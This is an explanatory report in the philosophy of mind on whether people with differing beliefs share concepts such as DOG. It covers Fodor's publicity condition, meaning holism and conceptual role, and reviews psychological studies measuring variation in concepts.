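# Can thinkers who hold different beliefs about the same thing fall under the same psychological generalisations?

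## What is a shared psychological generalisation, and what is it to share a concept?

People explain one another's behaviour by what they believe and want. For example, we might say that a woman left her desk because she was thirsty and thought there was water in the kitchen. Philosophers call this practice folk psychology, and much of scientific psychology has the same form, since it too describes people by what they remember, infer and prefer. These explanations depend on generalisations. Her thirst and her belief explain why she left because thirsty people tend to go where they think there is water. The practice therefore seems to assume that many people can have the same beliefs and desires, even though no two people agree about everything. The German logician Gottlob Frege was already asking in the 1890s how different minds could have the same thought, and the American philosopher Jerry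 Fodor later gave the problem its best-known modern form.

### Attitudes, contents and generalisations

Beliefs, desires, hopes and fears are all *propositional attitudes*. The entry on belief in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives their standard form as "S A that P", where S is a person, A is an attitude, and P is a sentence expressing a proposition, something that can be true or false. If one person hopes that it will rain and another fears that it will rain, they have different attitudes toward the same proposition. The sentence after "that" gives the attitude's *content*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* compares beliefs to assertions and desires to commands. A belief is true if its content matches how the world already is, and a desire is satisfied if its content comes about.

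Contents have parts, called *concepts*. The belief that cats are animals and the belief that animals sometimes bite have the concept ANIMAL in common (philosophers write the names of concepts in capitals). One reason to think that thoughts have reusable parts is the number of thoughts people can have. Margolis and Laurence (2007), in *The Ontology of Concepts*, repeat the psychologist George Miller's calculation that, with only ten words to choose from at each step, a speaker understands at least 10^20 sentences of twenty words, whereas a brain has roughly 10^11 neurons. People build thoughts from a limited stock of concepts rather than storing each thought separately, so the same concept recurs within one person's thinking. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) observes that without such recurrence a person could not even recall something. Whether the same concept also occurs in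 other people's thinking is a further, harder question.

Horgan and Woodward (1985), in *Folk Psychology Is Here to Stay*, give a very general example of a psychological generalisation. Suppose someone desires that p, and no other desire overrides this one. She believes that an action of kind K will bring it about that p and that K is within her power, and she does not believe that she has a preferable way to bring it about. Then, other things being equal, she does K.

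That principle requires little agreement between people. The letter p can stand for anything, and it has to stay fixed only within one person, so that what she wants is the same thing she thinks K will bring about. A creature that shared no thoughts with anyone else could still conform to the principle.

"Thirsty people seek water" is more demanding, because it mentions a particular content. It means roughly that people who are thirsty, and who know that water quenches thirst, want water and do what they think will get them some. The people it covers need not make the same movements. One turns on a tap, another buys a bottle, and a patient rings for the nurse. They are grouped together because they all want water. A generalisation that groups thinkers by the contents of their attitudes is an *intentional generalisation*, and here different people must have attitudes with the same content.

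### Three people at a gate

Imagine three people who think about dogs. One has bred them for thirty years. One has feared them ever since a dog bit him as a child. The third grew up on an island without dogs and has only read about them. Call them the breeder, the phobic and the islander. Each of them comes to a garden gate, stops, and leaves it shut, and a single generalisation seems to cover all three: *whoever believes a dangerous dog is behind the gate, and wants not to be bitten, leaves the gate shut.*

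The three may have formed the belief in different ways. The breeder hears a particular kind of growl, the phobic sees a paw under the gate and would have formed the belief on seeing any paw, and the islander reads the sign. The generalisation applies to anyone who has the belief and the desire, however they came to the belief. It also holds only other things being equal, so the breeder is not a counterexample if she opens the gate because the dog sounds hurt and she wants to help it more than she wants to avoid injury.

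A problem would arise if the three do not, strictly speaking, believe the same thing. If "dog" in the generalisation stands for the breeder's concept and the islander has a different one, the generalisation is true of the breeder but does not apply to the islander. We would then need a separate explanation for why the islander shut his gate, and another for why the phobic did.

The three certainly differ in what they associate with dogs. The breeder knows about gaits, litters and bad hips, and she may well picture a pointer when she thinks of a typical dog. The phobic pictures the Alsatian that bit him, and his heart speeds up. The islander can recite that dogs descend from wolves, but he doesn't know what a wet dog smells like.

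All of this belongs to their *conceptions* of dogs. In *Concepts*, a survey for cognitive scientists, Shea (2024) uses "concept" only for the mental representation that refers to a thing. He uses "conception", a term from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, for the information a thinker uses to categorise the thing and reason about it. A conception of dogs can include factual beliefs, a prototype (the features that dogs typically have), exemplars (particular remembered dogs), a rough theory of what makes a dog a dog, and sensory images and feelings.

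Psychologists had good reason to separate the two. For decades they tried to find out which of these bodies of information a concept was, but the experiments kept showing that people use several, and different ones on different occasions. As Shea notes, someone planning to hunt birds draws on different information from someone thinking of keeping one as a pet, so even a single person doesn't use the same conception every time they think about birds. The philosopher Edouard Machery concluded that psychology should give up the notion of a concept. In *Concepts versus conceptions (again)*, Rey (2010) replied that Machery was right about how widely people's conceptions vary but had overlooked the stability that explanation needs, which Rey thinks concepts supply.

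Everybody can agree, then, that the breeder's expertise, the phobic's racing heart and the islander's second-hand facts are differences of conception. The disagreement is about whether a difference of conception can *also* be a difference of concept: whether, for example, the phobic's conviction that dogs bite helps to make his concept the concept it is. Having two words for two things does not settle that. (Some psychologists use "concept" for the whole body of information. In their vocabulary the three have three different concepts by definition, but then it remains to ask what they have in common when they all leave the gate shut.)

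### Publicity

The requirement that people be able to have the same concepts is called *publicity*. In *Concepts*, Fodor (1998) makes it the last of five conditions on any acceptable theory of concepts. Concepts must be particular things in the mind, with causes and effects; they must apply to things in the world; they must combine into thoughts; people must be able to learn many of them; and they must be public, "the sorts of things that lots of people can, and do, share".

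Fodor argues first from cases in which he thinks two people obviously share a concept despite a difference that might seem to matter. He and Aristotle both have the concept FOOD, although they lived in very different cultures. He and Einstein both have TRIANGLE, despite the gap in their knowledge of mathematics. He shares TREE with Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy and must have learned about trees very differently, and HOUSE with a four-year-old, who knows much less about houses. The breeder and the islander differ in both experience and knowledge, so their case combines the differences in the Keller and four-year-old cases.

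The condition is quite mild in one way, since it rules out only theories on which almost everyone's concepts differ from almost everyone else's. It leaves room for real failures to share a concept, and there seem to be some. Glock (2009) mentions the historian's question of how the Greek concept of *eudaimonia* compares with the modern concept of happiness, and the possibility that some religious traditions lack a concept of freedom of religion that others have. These questions would make no sense if everyone automatically shared every concept.

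In another way it is very strong, because Fodor holds that if a theory distinguishes his concept DOG from Aristotle's, that is a weighty reason to doubt the theory. Likewise, he holds that if a laboratory procedure distinguishes the two concepts, it probably does not measure who has which concept. A hunch about Aristotle is not enough to support these claims alone.

The main argument is about water. Suppose everyone else's concept WATER differs from Fodor's. To want water is to have a desire with the concept WATER in its content, so nobody else has the desire that Fodor has when he is thirsty. It follows, in his words, that "only I have ever wanted a drink of water". "Thirsty people seek water" would then be true only of Fodor. Other people could not even state this generalisation, because they use the word "water" to express a different concept. And if a concept changes whenever its owner's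 beliefs do, the generalisation may not cover Fodor as he was last year.

This argument establishes what people would lose if they did not share concepts, but not that they do share them. It also assumes that psychology needs generalisations of this sort and that people must have exactly the same concept to fall under one. Philosophers have challenged both assumptions. Many think that similar concepts would be enough, which Fodor denies because he thinks similarity presupposes sameness somewhere. Lalumera (2005), in *Are Concepts Public?*, finds three strengths of publicity in the dispute. On the strongest, two people's concepts must refer to the same things and represent them in the same way. The middle reading requires the same reference and some overlap in how they represent it, and the weakest requires only the same reference. She takes Fodor to need the strongest. On the weakest, the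 breeder, the phobic and the islander share DOG, since all three are keeping track of the same animals.

Communication and disagreement also give us reasons for wanting publicity. When the breeder shouts to the islander that the dog is loose, it is natural to think that he comes to have the very thought she was expressing. In *The Publicity of Thought*, Onofri (2017) bases his case for publicity mainly on this picture of communication. As for disagreement, the phobic says that dogs are dangerous and the breeder says they are not. But if they have different concepts, she is not denying what he says, just as someone talking about river banks does not contradict someone talking about financial banks.

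A similar problem arises when someone changes his mind. Suppose that after therapy the phobic stops believing that dogs are dangerous. If his concept of dogs changed along with the belief, he can no longer think what he used to think, and so he has not rejected it. Memory raises the same issue, so Onofri applies publicity to one person at different times as well as to different people.

Nothing guarantees that one relation between thinkers serves all of these purposes. Lalumera, for instance, argues that sameness of reference alone is enough for communication to begin. This report is mainly about how shared concepts support psychological generalisations, and an account of sharing that is good enough for explaining communication may or may not be good enough for explaining what people do.

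### Types, tokens and abstract objects

The usual explanation of how three people can have the same concept uses a distinction from the study of signs. If someone writes "dog" twice on a blackboard, there are two inscriptions, or *tokens*, of one word, the *type*. Fodor thinks of concepts as something like words in an inner language. The breeder and the islander each have their own token of DOG, just as each would make a separate noise in saying the word aloud. They share the concept because their tokens belong to the same type.

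Frege argued that an idea in one person's mind can never be an idea in another's, so whatever two people share must lie outside both minds. His followers identify concepts with *senses*, which are abstract objects that different people can grasp. On this view, if Jill and Bob both believe that grass is green, they believe the same proposition, and concepts are its parts. Margolis and Laurence argue that Frege confused types with tokens, and that his reasoning would also show that two people can never utter the same sentence.

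Glock defends Frege with a dilemma. Types can be common to many people, but types are abstract and sit in nobody's head. Tokens sit in heads and have effects there, but no two people share one. Fodor requires concepts to be mental particulars and also requires people to share them, and no single thing meets both requirements. Two women with the same model of bicycle do in a sense ride the same bicycle, Glock says, but it would be perverse to add that they share one individual machine. (He prefers the word "shareability" to "publicity" for a related reason: his nose is public, since anybody can look at it, but he is glad to say he shares it with no one.)

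Glock seems to be right that what two people have in common cannot be an item that exists in only one of them. But Fodor could concede that the word "concept" strictly names the type, keep his tokens as the things that cause behaviour, and lose very little that matters to the generalisations. All three people at the gate can believe that a dangerous dog is behind it, whether that means that they have three tokens of one type or that they grasp one abstract sense.

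Neither account gives the conditions under which this *is* true. Written words can be grouped more or less by spelling, but it is much less clear how to group thoughts. Onofri points out that a theory needs some way of completing the sentence "this thought is the same thought as that one if and only if...". Under a very strict criterion, no two people will have the same thought. A very loose one may treat the thought that the morning star is bright and the thought that the evening star is bright as the same, even though an astronomer who has not realised that the morning star is the evening star can believe the first and doubt the second. Frege's followers also need a criterion, since they have to explain which sense the islander grasps, given how little he has in common with the breeder. If the answer depends on what each thinker believes about dogs, the three at the gate may have three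 different concepts.

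## Why do differences in belief threaten shared generalisations?

Whether the breeder, the phobic and the islander have different concepts of dogs, as well as different beliefs about them, depends on what gives a concept its content. One popular answer is its *conceptual role*, meaning the pattern of inferences and uses in which the concept figures for a particular thinker. If that answer is right, there is an argument that hardly anyone shares a concept with anyone else:

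1. The conceptual role of a concept or belief fixes its content, at least in part.
2. No principled line separates the inferences that fix content from the inferences that don't.
3. So all of a concept's inferences fix its content.
4. No two thinkers accept all the same inferences, and no thinker goes on accepting the same ones for long.
5. So no two thinkers have beliefs or desires with the same content, and neither does one thinker at two different times.
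6. A generalisation that mentions a content applies only to thinkers who have attitudes with that content.
7. So each such generalisation covers one thinker, at one time.

The view that all the inferences involving a concept fix its content is a form of *meaning holism*. The breeder infers that a dog coming in from the rain will smell, and the islander doesn't. A strict holist would say that this difference alone gives them different concepts of dogs, so they do not both believe that a dangerous dog is behind the gate.

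Differences also spread from one concept to the next. *Meaning Holism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2014) gives the example of a thinker who connects squirrels with animals, animals with koalas, and koalas with Australia, so that a disagreement about Australia becomes a difference in the concept SQUIRREL. Strict holism even undermines ordinary reasoning, because drawing a new conclusion changes a thinker's beliefs and therefore what her premises meant, which makes her inference invalid.

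### Fodor's two versions

In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor put the argument in terms of which propositions a thinker treats as relevant to which others. Senor (1992), in *Two-factor theories, meaning holism, and intentionalistic psychology*, defines a proposition P as an *epistemic liaison* of another proposition Q, for a given thinker, if the thinker takes the truth or falsity of P to be relevant to whether Q is true. For most people, the sports page is relevant to whether the local basketball team won last night, and the colour of grass isn't. Senor defines meaning holism as the claim that all of a belief's epistemic liaisons together determine its content.

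Fodor thought that every argument for holism has the same three steps. The first is to argue that at least some of a belief's epistemic liaisons determine its content. The second is to argue that there is no principled way to say which ones, so either all of them do or none does. The third is to conclude that they all do.

In *Staving Off Catastrophe*, Jones, Mulaire and Stich (1991) illustrate the result with two people who both say that Maria Callas was a better singer than Renata Tebaldi. One thinks the opinion of the broadcaster Robert J. Lurtsema is relevant and the other doesn't, so by Fodor's definition they have different beliefs. Since any two people will differ somewhere in what they treat as relevant, no two people ever share a state of belief, except perhaps by accident, and psychological generalisations don't generalise. Fodor did not accept this conclusion, but he didn't think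 he had refuted holism either. He settled for what he called a Scotch verdict of "not proven".

The second version comes from *Holism: A Shopper's Guide* (1992), which Fodor wrote with Ernest Lepore. *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, an article based on the same material, states two premises. The first is that an expression's inferential relations at least partly constitute its meaning. The second is that there is no principled distinction between the relations that do this and the rest. Supposedly, it follows that all of them constitute its meaning.

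The logic is much the same as in 1987, but Fodor and Lepore think the conclusion is outlandish and take this as a reason to examine closely the idea that inferences constitute meaning at all. According to Jacob (2020), in *Coping with informational atomism*, Fodor was hostile to holism because he thought it threatened psychological laws and led to relativism, which he found deeply offensive.

### Why accept conceptual role in the first place?

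The main reason to keep the first premise, despite these consequences, is that reference alone seems too coarse to explain what people do. Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta and did not want to marry his mother, but Jocasta was his mother. If the content of a desire depended only on which people and things it is about, he would have both wanted and not wanted the same thing, and we couldn't explain why he went through with the wedding. It is much more natural to say that he had two ways of thinking of one woman. He drew different conclusions from "she is Jocasta" and "she is my mother", and conceptual role captures that difference.

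Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, makes a similar point using himself as the example. If Ned Block believes "I am in danger of being run over", he jumps aside. If he believes "Ned Block is in danger of being run over", he may stay where he is if he has forgotten that he is Ned Block. The two beliefs are about the same man and the same danger, but they affect his behaviour differently.

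Block also explains conceptual role by comparing it to the culinary role of herring. Herring have many causes and effects, and their culinary role consists of those that involve human dining. Amusing penguins, for instance, is not part of it. Similarly, a mental symbol's conceptual role consists of those of its causes and effects that bear on inference, decision and the like. For example, a symbol means "if... then" for a thinker when it leads her to infer "Felix is an animal" from "if Felix is a cat, then Felix is an animal" and "Felix is a cat", and to infer "Felix is not a cat" from the same conditional and "Felix is not an animal".

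The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts two other considerations among the routes to holism. The first is that students learn "force", "mass" and "kinetic energy" together, along with ways of solving problems, rather than from definitions in terms they already understand. This suggests that the words' meanings depend on one another. The second comes from some recent theories, usually associated with large language models, that identify a word's meaning with its pattern of occurrence across a body of text.

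Philosophers brought in conceptual role largely to improve psychological explanation, because it distinguishes desires that have the same reference. But a theory fine-grained enough to distinguish Oedipus's two desires may also distinguish the breeder's belief from the phobic's, and then the generalisation about the gate no longer covers them both.

### Quine and the missing line

The obvious solution is to say that only some inferences matter for having a concept. One might think that the islander must infer "animal" from "dog" to have the concept DOG, but needn't infer "smells when wet".

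This looks like the old philosophical distinction between analytic and synthetic sentences, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* illustrates with two examples. "Ophthalmologists are doctors" is *analytic* because anyone who knows what the words mean seems able to know that it is true. "Ophthalmologists are ill-humored" is *synthetic* because knowing that it is true would also require knowing something about ophthalmologists. If the distinction is sound, we can say that analytic inferences, but not synthetic ones, fix content.

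The American philosopher W. V. Quine attacked the distinction in 1951. He argued that an experiment tests a hypothesis only together with many background assumptions, including assumptions about the apparatus and even some mathematics. When the result comes out wrong, scientists can revise the hypothesis or any of these assumptions. So it is hard to tell whether meaning alone protects a statement from revision or people are just very reluctant to give it up.

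Rives (2005), in *Concepts: Taking Psychological Explanation Seriously*, illustrates the difficulty with the dispute over same-sex marriage. Some opponents said that marriage is by definition between a man and a woman, while other people found nothing contradictory in the idea of a same-sex marriage. Each side may have found its own view obvious. Quine's challenge is to say what fact about these people would settle whether the inference from "married" to "heterosexual" is part of the concept MARRIAGE or only a deeply held belief about marriage. The inference's seeming obvious or compelling wouldn't settle it, because a deeply held belief can seem that way too.

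### How unlikely is a full match?

Suppose for now that no such line exists and every belief counts. How often would two people have the same concept?

We can roughly model a concept as a set of *n* yes/no beliefs. If two people have a 90% chance of agreeing on each belief, independently of the others, the chance that they agree on all of them is 0.9ⁿ.

| Beliefs in the concept | Chance that two people match on all of them | Expected matches among 8 billion people |
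|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 2.8 billion |
| 30 | 4% | 340 million |
| 100 | 0.003% | 210,000 |
| 250 | 0.0000000004% | 0.03 |

Even people who share nearly all their beliefs rarely share every one. With a hundred beliefs, a person could still expect about 210,000 people around the world to match her on all of them, so she would not be the only one with her concept. The expected number of matches drops below one at 217 beliefs.

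The same calculation applies to one person over time. If someone has 250 beliefs about dogs, and each has a 1% chance of changing in a given year, the chance that her concept stays the same through the year is about 8%.

Assuming that beliefs are independent makes matches look rarer than they are, because beliefs come in clusters. Someone who thinks that dogs are mammals will also think that dogs have lungs. If a hundred beliefs came in ten bundles, and thinkers shared either all or none of the beliefs in each bundle, the chance of a full match would rise to 35%.

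Other considerations make a match between two people less likely. A strict holist has to count beliefs about everything connected with dogs, and there may be thousands. People also hold their beliefs with different degrees of confidence. In 1977 the philosopher Hartry Field proposed that two sentences have the same conceptual role for a thinker if she gives them the same probability conditional on every other sentence. Two people would almost never match on these probabilities, and Field offered his definition only for comparing sentences within one person's thinking.

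More seriously, the sums depend on the assumption that two people who say yes to "dogs are animals" agree about something. They agree only if they mean the same thing by "animals", which the holist denies. The figures therefore measure only how often people accept the same sentences, and the problem for strict holism is worse than they suggest.

### If there is no line, does everything count?

The weakest step is the inference from "there is no principled line" to "everything counts". Block, in *Holism, Mental and Semantic*, points out that no principled line separates the number of hairs on a bald man from the number on a man who isn't bald, yet nobody concludes that everyone is bald. Fodor and Lepore concede that the inference is a slippery-slope argument, and that such arguments notoriously lead from truth to falsehood.

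Jones and colleagues add that sciences often get by without sharp lines. Today's echidnas descend from animals that were not echidnas, and biologists generalise about echidnas even though the change did not happen at any particular generation. Jones and colleagues also complain that Fodor's holist is a straw man. The holist Fodor quotes at greatest length is Stich, one of the three authors, and Stich had claimed only that beliefs with *substantially* different surroundings differ in content.

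This is a fair answer to the demand for a precise boundary, but it helps less with people who are far from the central cases. The islander's beliefs about dogs may well differ substantially from the breeder's, and the generalisation needs to cover him too. Even a vague boundary has to be drawn somewhere, and Yen (2017) argues that anyone who says that some inferences fix content and others do not will need a principled difference in kind between them.

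Fodor and Lepore reject the argument for another reason. People can understand phrases they have never heard, presumably because the meaning of a phrase depends only on the meanings of its words and how they fit together. An analytic inference, such as the one from "brown cow" to "brown animal", comes from the words. But suppose someone thinks that brown cows are dangerous, although most cows and most brown things are, in her view, harmless. Her inference from "brown cow" to "dangerous" is part of the phrase's conceptual role, but it doesn't seem to come from the roles of "brown" and "cow".

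Fodor and Lepore use this to argue that the argument for holism fails whether or not there is an analytic/synthetic distinction. If there is one, it provides a principled line. If there isn't, conceptual roles don't combine in the way that meanings do, so meaning isn't conceptual role. They suspect that Quine was right to reject the distinction. Boghossian's *Inferential Role Semantics and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* quotes their book's conclusion that conceptual role semantics is false.

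Block (1993), in *Holism, Hyper-analyticity and Hyper-compositionality*, replies that the holist can put more into the roles of words. If the role of "cow" includes the inference to "dangerous if brown", then the role of "brown cow" follows from the roles of its parts. He says nobody would object to this unless they already thought that some inferences should stay out of a word's role, which is the original question about holism. The point about phrases is therefore not a separate argument against holism. Block seems to be right about that, but he grants that his reply doesn't explain how people actually build new thoughts out of old ones, and that a holist would need a further psychological theory to explain it.

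### Can psychology draw the line?

On a *molecular* or *localist* view, only some of a concept's connections fix its content. A localist could revive the traditional analytic truths to pick out those connections, but Block doubts that there are enough of them. For example, cats are grown-up kittens, dogs are grown-up puppies, and both are animals and living things. Without the words "cat", "dog", "kitten" and "puppy", we couldn't use these truths to work out which concept is which.

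Localists have therefore looked to psychology. Rives holds that Quine's arguments are inadequate, and he defends the analytic/synthetic distinction as a hypothesis in explanatory psychology, to be judged by the evidence. Weiskopf, in *Atomism, pluralism, and conceptual content*, describes in more detail what that evidence might be. When psychologists explain how people categorise things and reason about them, they propose mental structures of limited size. For example, a prototype lists a category's typical features, and a causal model records how those features depend on one another, such as that hunger makes a cat scratch and happiness makes it purr. A person's causal model of cats does not contain everything she knows about cats. If these proposals are correct, a concept includes only what is in the structure, which gives a principled line between what belongs to the concept and what doesn't.

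Weiskopf says that which features get into the structure depends on how the mind acquires and uses its representations. A feature may be included because the thinker often relies on it, because it suits the task at hand, or because it has worked before. He doesn't think any deeper explanation is needed.

I think this is a good reply to the claim that no line exists, at least if the models hold up, but it doesn't show that the line falls in the same place for everyone. The phobic relies on "bites" whenever he thinks about dogs, and the breeder hardly ever does, so by Weiskopf's criteria the feature might belong to his concept and not to hers. A smaller set of features makes a match more likely. With five features and 90% agreement on each, two people match on all five 59% of the time, and with 99% agreement on each, they do so 95% of the time. So localism can save the generalisations if the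 core is small and nearly everyone agrees on it, but whether that is true is an empirical matter, and a principled line does not guarantee it.

The philosopher Akeel Bilgrami argues that the beliefs that count towards a shared concept vary from one situation to the next. If someone offers you sugar for your coffee, the only beliefs about sugar that matter are that it is sweet, looks a certain way and so on, and you probably share those with the person offering. For that conversation, you can both have the same concept of sugar, whatever else you believe about it. This works well when people's differences are irrelevant to what they are doing, but badly otherwise. If the phobic and the breeder are arguing about whether dogs are dangerous, we could leave the disputed belief out of the shared content, but that belief is likely to affect what each of them does at the gate.

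### Does every difference make a difference?

The argument also has a gap that drawing a line between beliefs would not fill. Even if all of a thinker's beliefs help to determine the content of her concept, it does not follow that every change in her beliefs changes that content.

Jackman (1999), in *Moderate Holism and the Instability Thesis*, argues that a concept's content can depend on all of a person's beliefs without changing whenever one of them does. Similarly, a student's final letter grade depends on all her exams, quizzes and homework, but two students with different marks can both get a B, and one more point on a quiz usually won't change the grade. The function from marks to grades is many-to-one. If the function from beliefs to contents is also many-to-one, people with different beliefs can have the same concept. Jackman calls this *moderate* holism. Under *radical* holism,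 the function is one-to-one, so every difference in belief produces a difference in content.

The philosopher David Lewis suggested a simple function of this kind, in which a state can fit its defining role by fitting *most* of it. If three inferences define the word "if", then a thinker means "if" by a symbol as long as she accepts at least two of them.

This makes an enormous difference to the arithmetic. Imagine that a concept has a hundred defining beliefs and that each person accepts each of them with a probability of 95%. Any two people then agree on a given belief about 90% of the time, as before, and they almost never match on all hundred. But it is virtually certain that both accept more than fifty. On a rule of "all", hardly anyone shares the concept, and on a rule of "most", practically everyone does, although the people and their beliefs are exactly the same. (Lewis's rule has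 the drawback that two different concepts might both meet a loose enough standard. It also helps itself to the idea that different people can accept the same A, B and C.)

Jackman's own proposal is that, roughly, a speaker's word refers to whatever set of things would make the most of her beliefs true, with extra weight given to the beliefs most central to her thinking. Peter thinks that elephants are afraid of mice and Mary does not. Elephants are still the animals that make the most of each person's elephant beliefs true, so both are thinking about elephants and they really disagree. The weighting handles mistakes. Someone who often calls salamanders "lizards" does not thereby mean "lizard or salamander", because that interpretation would make more central beliefs false, such as the belief that all lizards are reptiles.

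The reply shows that the argument is invalid as it stands. To repair it, the holist's opponent has to add that the function from beliefs to contents is one-to-one. Some philosophers are already committed to this because they think the content of a concept is its conceptual role, so that a different role is a different content. Jackman agrees that these philosophers can't use his reply.

For everyone else, the difficulty is to find the right function. If contents are references, the breeder and the phobic share the concept DOG, but Oedipus's two ways of thinking of Jocasta also have the same content, which is the problem conceptual role was supposed to solve. Psychology would need a function coarse enough to group the breeder with the phobic but fine enough to distinguish Oedipus's two desires. Jackman doesn't offer one. He sets aside whether truth and reference are enough for reporting people's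 beliefs, and suggests that we could compare people's finer-grained conceptions by similarity.

### Many meanings for one concept

Eric Lormand's *How to Be a Meaning Holist* (1996) tries to show that even the most extreme holism leaves people with plenty in common. *Multiple Meanings and the Stability of Content* (Margolis and Laurence 1998) sets out his proposal and replies to it.

Lormand thinks that a concept has many meanings. He divides its inferential links into *units*, each of which is a rough test for when to apply the concept, and he counts each unit as one of its meanings. Larry's concept BIRD has three units: "feathered flying animal", "thing called 'a bird' by mommy", and "thing similar enough to these examples". His brother Moe, who may be blind, has only the one about mommy. Since they share that unit, they can agree that Tweetie is a bird, at least in the sense that mommy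 calls it one. Two people therefore need to share only one unit rather than all of them, which is far easier.

Margolis and Laurence first object that sharing a meaning is not the same as having the same concept. Suppose Larry wrongly thinks that birds croak and that Susie is afraid of birds, while Moe correctly thinks both things about frogs. Larry's BIRD might share more units with Moe's FROG than with Moe's BIRD.

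Their main objection is that the units are no more stable than the concepts, because units are themselves made of concepts, such as FEATHER and ANIMAL. Suppose Larry learns something new about feathers. For a strict holist, this changes his concept FEATHER, and with it the unit "feathered flying animal", and so BIRD. He believes that birds are animals, so ANIMAL changes too, then HUMAN, then MOMMY, and then "thing called 'a bird' by mommy", the unit he shared with Moe. Lormand could exempt a few basic units from holism, or add the concept's referent to its list of meanings, but then all of the stability would come from the theory's non-holistic parts.

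This refutes Lormand's claim that even extreme holism allows stable meanings. But every step in the chain from feathers to mommy depends on the assumption that a change in belief changes the content. A moderate holist like Jackman could say that learning one new fact about feathers doesn't change the content of FEATHER, so the first step would fail. Lormand's units might work well enough in such a theory, but the many-to-one function would then keep them stable, not the idea of multiple meanings.

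### Can a holist live with the conclusion?

Block accepts much more of the argument than Jackman does. He grants that any particular holistic state occurs only rarely and briefly, and he compares it to the total state of a computer, including every register and cell on the hard disk. A computer is hardly ever in the same total state twice, but there are still laws about how one state leads to the next. Like many others, he also proposes replacing sameness of meaning with degrees of similarity.

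Fodor and Lepore give the example that the belief that one is in immediate danger causes a release of adrenalin. If holism is true, people do not share a single belief that one is in immediate danger, because each person has a slightly different one. Block answers that this generalisation was never a proper law. It is like the statement that large slippery rocks on mountaintops can damage cars on the roads below, which is true but is not a law of physics. On his view, real psychological laws will be about *any* goal and *any* action, like Horgan and Woodward's principle, so they do not require shared contents.

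The comparison with rocks doesn't quite work. The statement about rocks may not be a law, but it is true of many rocks, because many of them are large, slippery and on top of mountains. If strict holism is right, the statement about danger is true of few people. Block can explain why psychologists should not count "thirsty people seek water" among their basic laws, but he still has to explain why it works so well, and for that he seems to need his other proposal, about similarity.

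Pessin's *In Defense of Conceptual Holism* (1995) admits that holism has, in principle, the problems that Fodor and Lepore describe, but argues that it avoids them in practice and that its implications may well be desirable. The gate example gives this view some support, since all three people leave the gate shut, and a prediction that they would is correct whether or not their beliefs are strictly the same. But the defence depends on people's differences usually being small, or at least not affecting what they do, and establishing that requires empirical evidence.

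## How much do people's understandings of the same thing actually differ?

Since the 1970s, psychologists have been measuring how much people differ in their understanding of the same things. Usually they ask people which things resemble each other, which features a thing has or which members of a category are typical, and compare the answers. Ideally they also ask each person the same questions twice, because people can be careless. A difference between two people's answers means little unless it is larger than the difference between one person's answers on the two occasions.

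### Counting concepts of a penguin

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, tried to count how many versions of a common concept there are. They recruited 1,799 people in the United States online. Half judged a set of ten animals and half a set of ten politicians. Each participant saw one target, such as a finch, with 36 pairs of other items, and said which item in each pair was more similar to the target, for example whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Participants answered every question twice and also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them. They gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, so few of them can have been answering at random.

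The researchers then sorted the people who had judged each word into clusters. Roughly, two people belong in the same cluster if their answers differ no more than one person's first and second answers do. The statistical model is biased against extra clusters. Before it uses any answers, the hundred-and-first person has only a 1 in 101 chance of starting a new one. With up to 100 people per word, the model found 5 to 13 clusters for the animals and 9 to 19 for the politicians.

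A sample will miss rare variants, so Marti and colleagues borrowed a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have failed to catch. If many species turn up only once, there are probably others that didn't turn up at all. In its basic form, the formula adds about f₁²/(2f₂) to the count, where f₁ is the number of clusters with one member and f₂ the number with two. For a sample of 12 clusters, four with one member and two with two, the estimate for the whole population is about 16. Marti and colleagues' estimates ranged from about 5 to 50 variants per word.

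How people are distributed among the variants of a concept matters more than the number of variants, since a word could have fifty variants and 99% of people could still share one. Marti and colleagues estimate that two randomly chosen people have the same concept of an animal 14% to 70% of the time, depending on the animal, and the same concept of a politician 13% to 33% of the time. Seven equally common variants would give a 14% chance of a match, while a 70% chance requires at least 70% of people to share one variant. Even 13% is far higher than we would expect if strict holism were true.

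In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about features, such as "Is a finch smart?", and the number of clusters was much the same: 6 to 11 for animals and 6 to 16 for politicians. Most people agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful. Most agreed that Donald Trump is rich and not humble, and they disagreed about whether he is interesting. (Some of them may have disagreed about what "interesting" means, as Marti and colleagues acknowledge.)

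The exact figures should be treated with some caution. The model's starting assumptions imply about five clusters among a hundred people, so a result of five is less informative than a result of nineteen. It also has to divide people into groups even if they vary by degree, for instance in how much weight they give to an animal's habitat. Marti and colleagues report agreement between people as low as 33% for some words, but this can't be the plain rate of agreement, because two people picked at random from a large group will agree on a two-way question about half the time or more, however the group is split. On the other hand, participants answered only a few dozen similarity questions about each word, and more questions would probably have revealed more differences.

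People were mostly unaware of the variation. They typically guessed that about two thirds of the others agreed with their answer, whether the true figure was 10% or 70%. Even people whose answer almost nobody else gave tended to think they were in the majority.

### Borderline furniture and typical sports

In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) asked 30 Princeton students whether each of 540 items belonged to a given category, and asked them again about a month later. The students agreed in both sessions that chairs are furniture and cucumbers aren't. They disagreed about intermediate cases such as bookends, and often changed their minds between sessions.

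Hampton, in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, reanalysed their data and found that the chance of a "yes" largely followed how typical of the category people thought the item was. He traced some of the exceptions to items that people didn't know well. Some disagreement about borderline cases is systematic, though. *Investigating Individual Differences in Concepts* (Hampton, 2020) describes a study in which the psychologists Verheyen and Storms found subgroups of people who draw the boundary of a category in different places. For example, some people may be more inclined to count games of skill such as chess as sports, and others physical exertion such as hill walking.

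People also differ about clear members of a category. Barsalou (1987), in *The Instability of Graded Structure*, summarised experiments in which students judged how typical members of a category were, then judged them again later. Bellezza ran similar tests in which students listed members of categories or defined them. The table gives the average correlations, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

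| Task | Same person, two occasions | Two different people |
|---|---|---|
| Judging typicality (Barsalou) | .92 after an hour, .87 after a day, about .80 after a week or more | about .5 |
| Listing members (Bellezza) | about .7 after a week | about .4 |
| Giving definitions (Bellezza) | about .5 after a week | about .2 |

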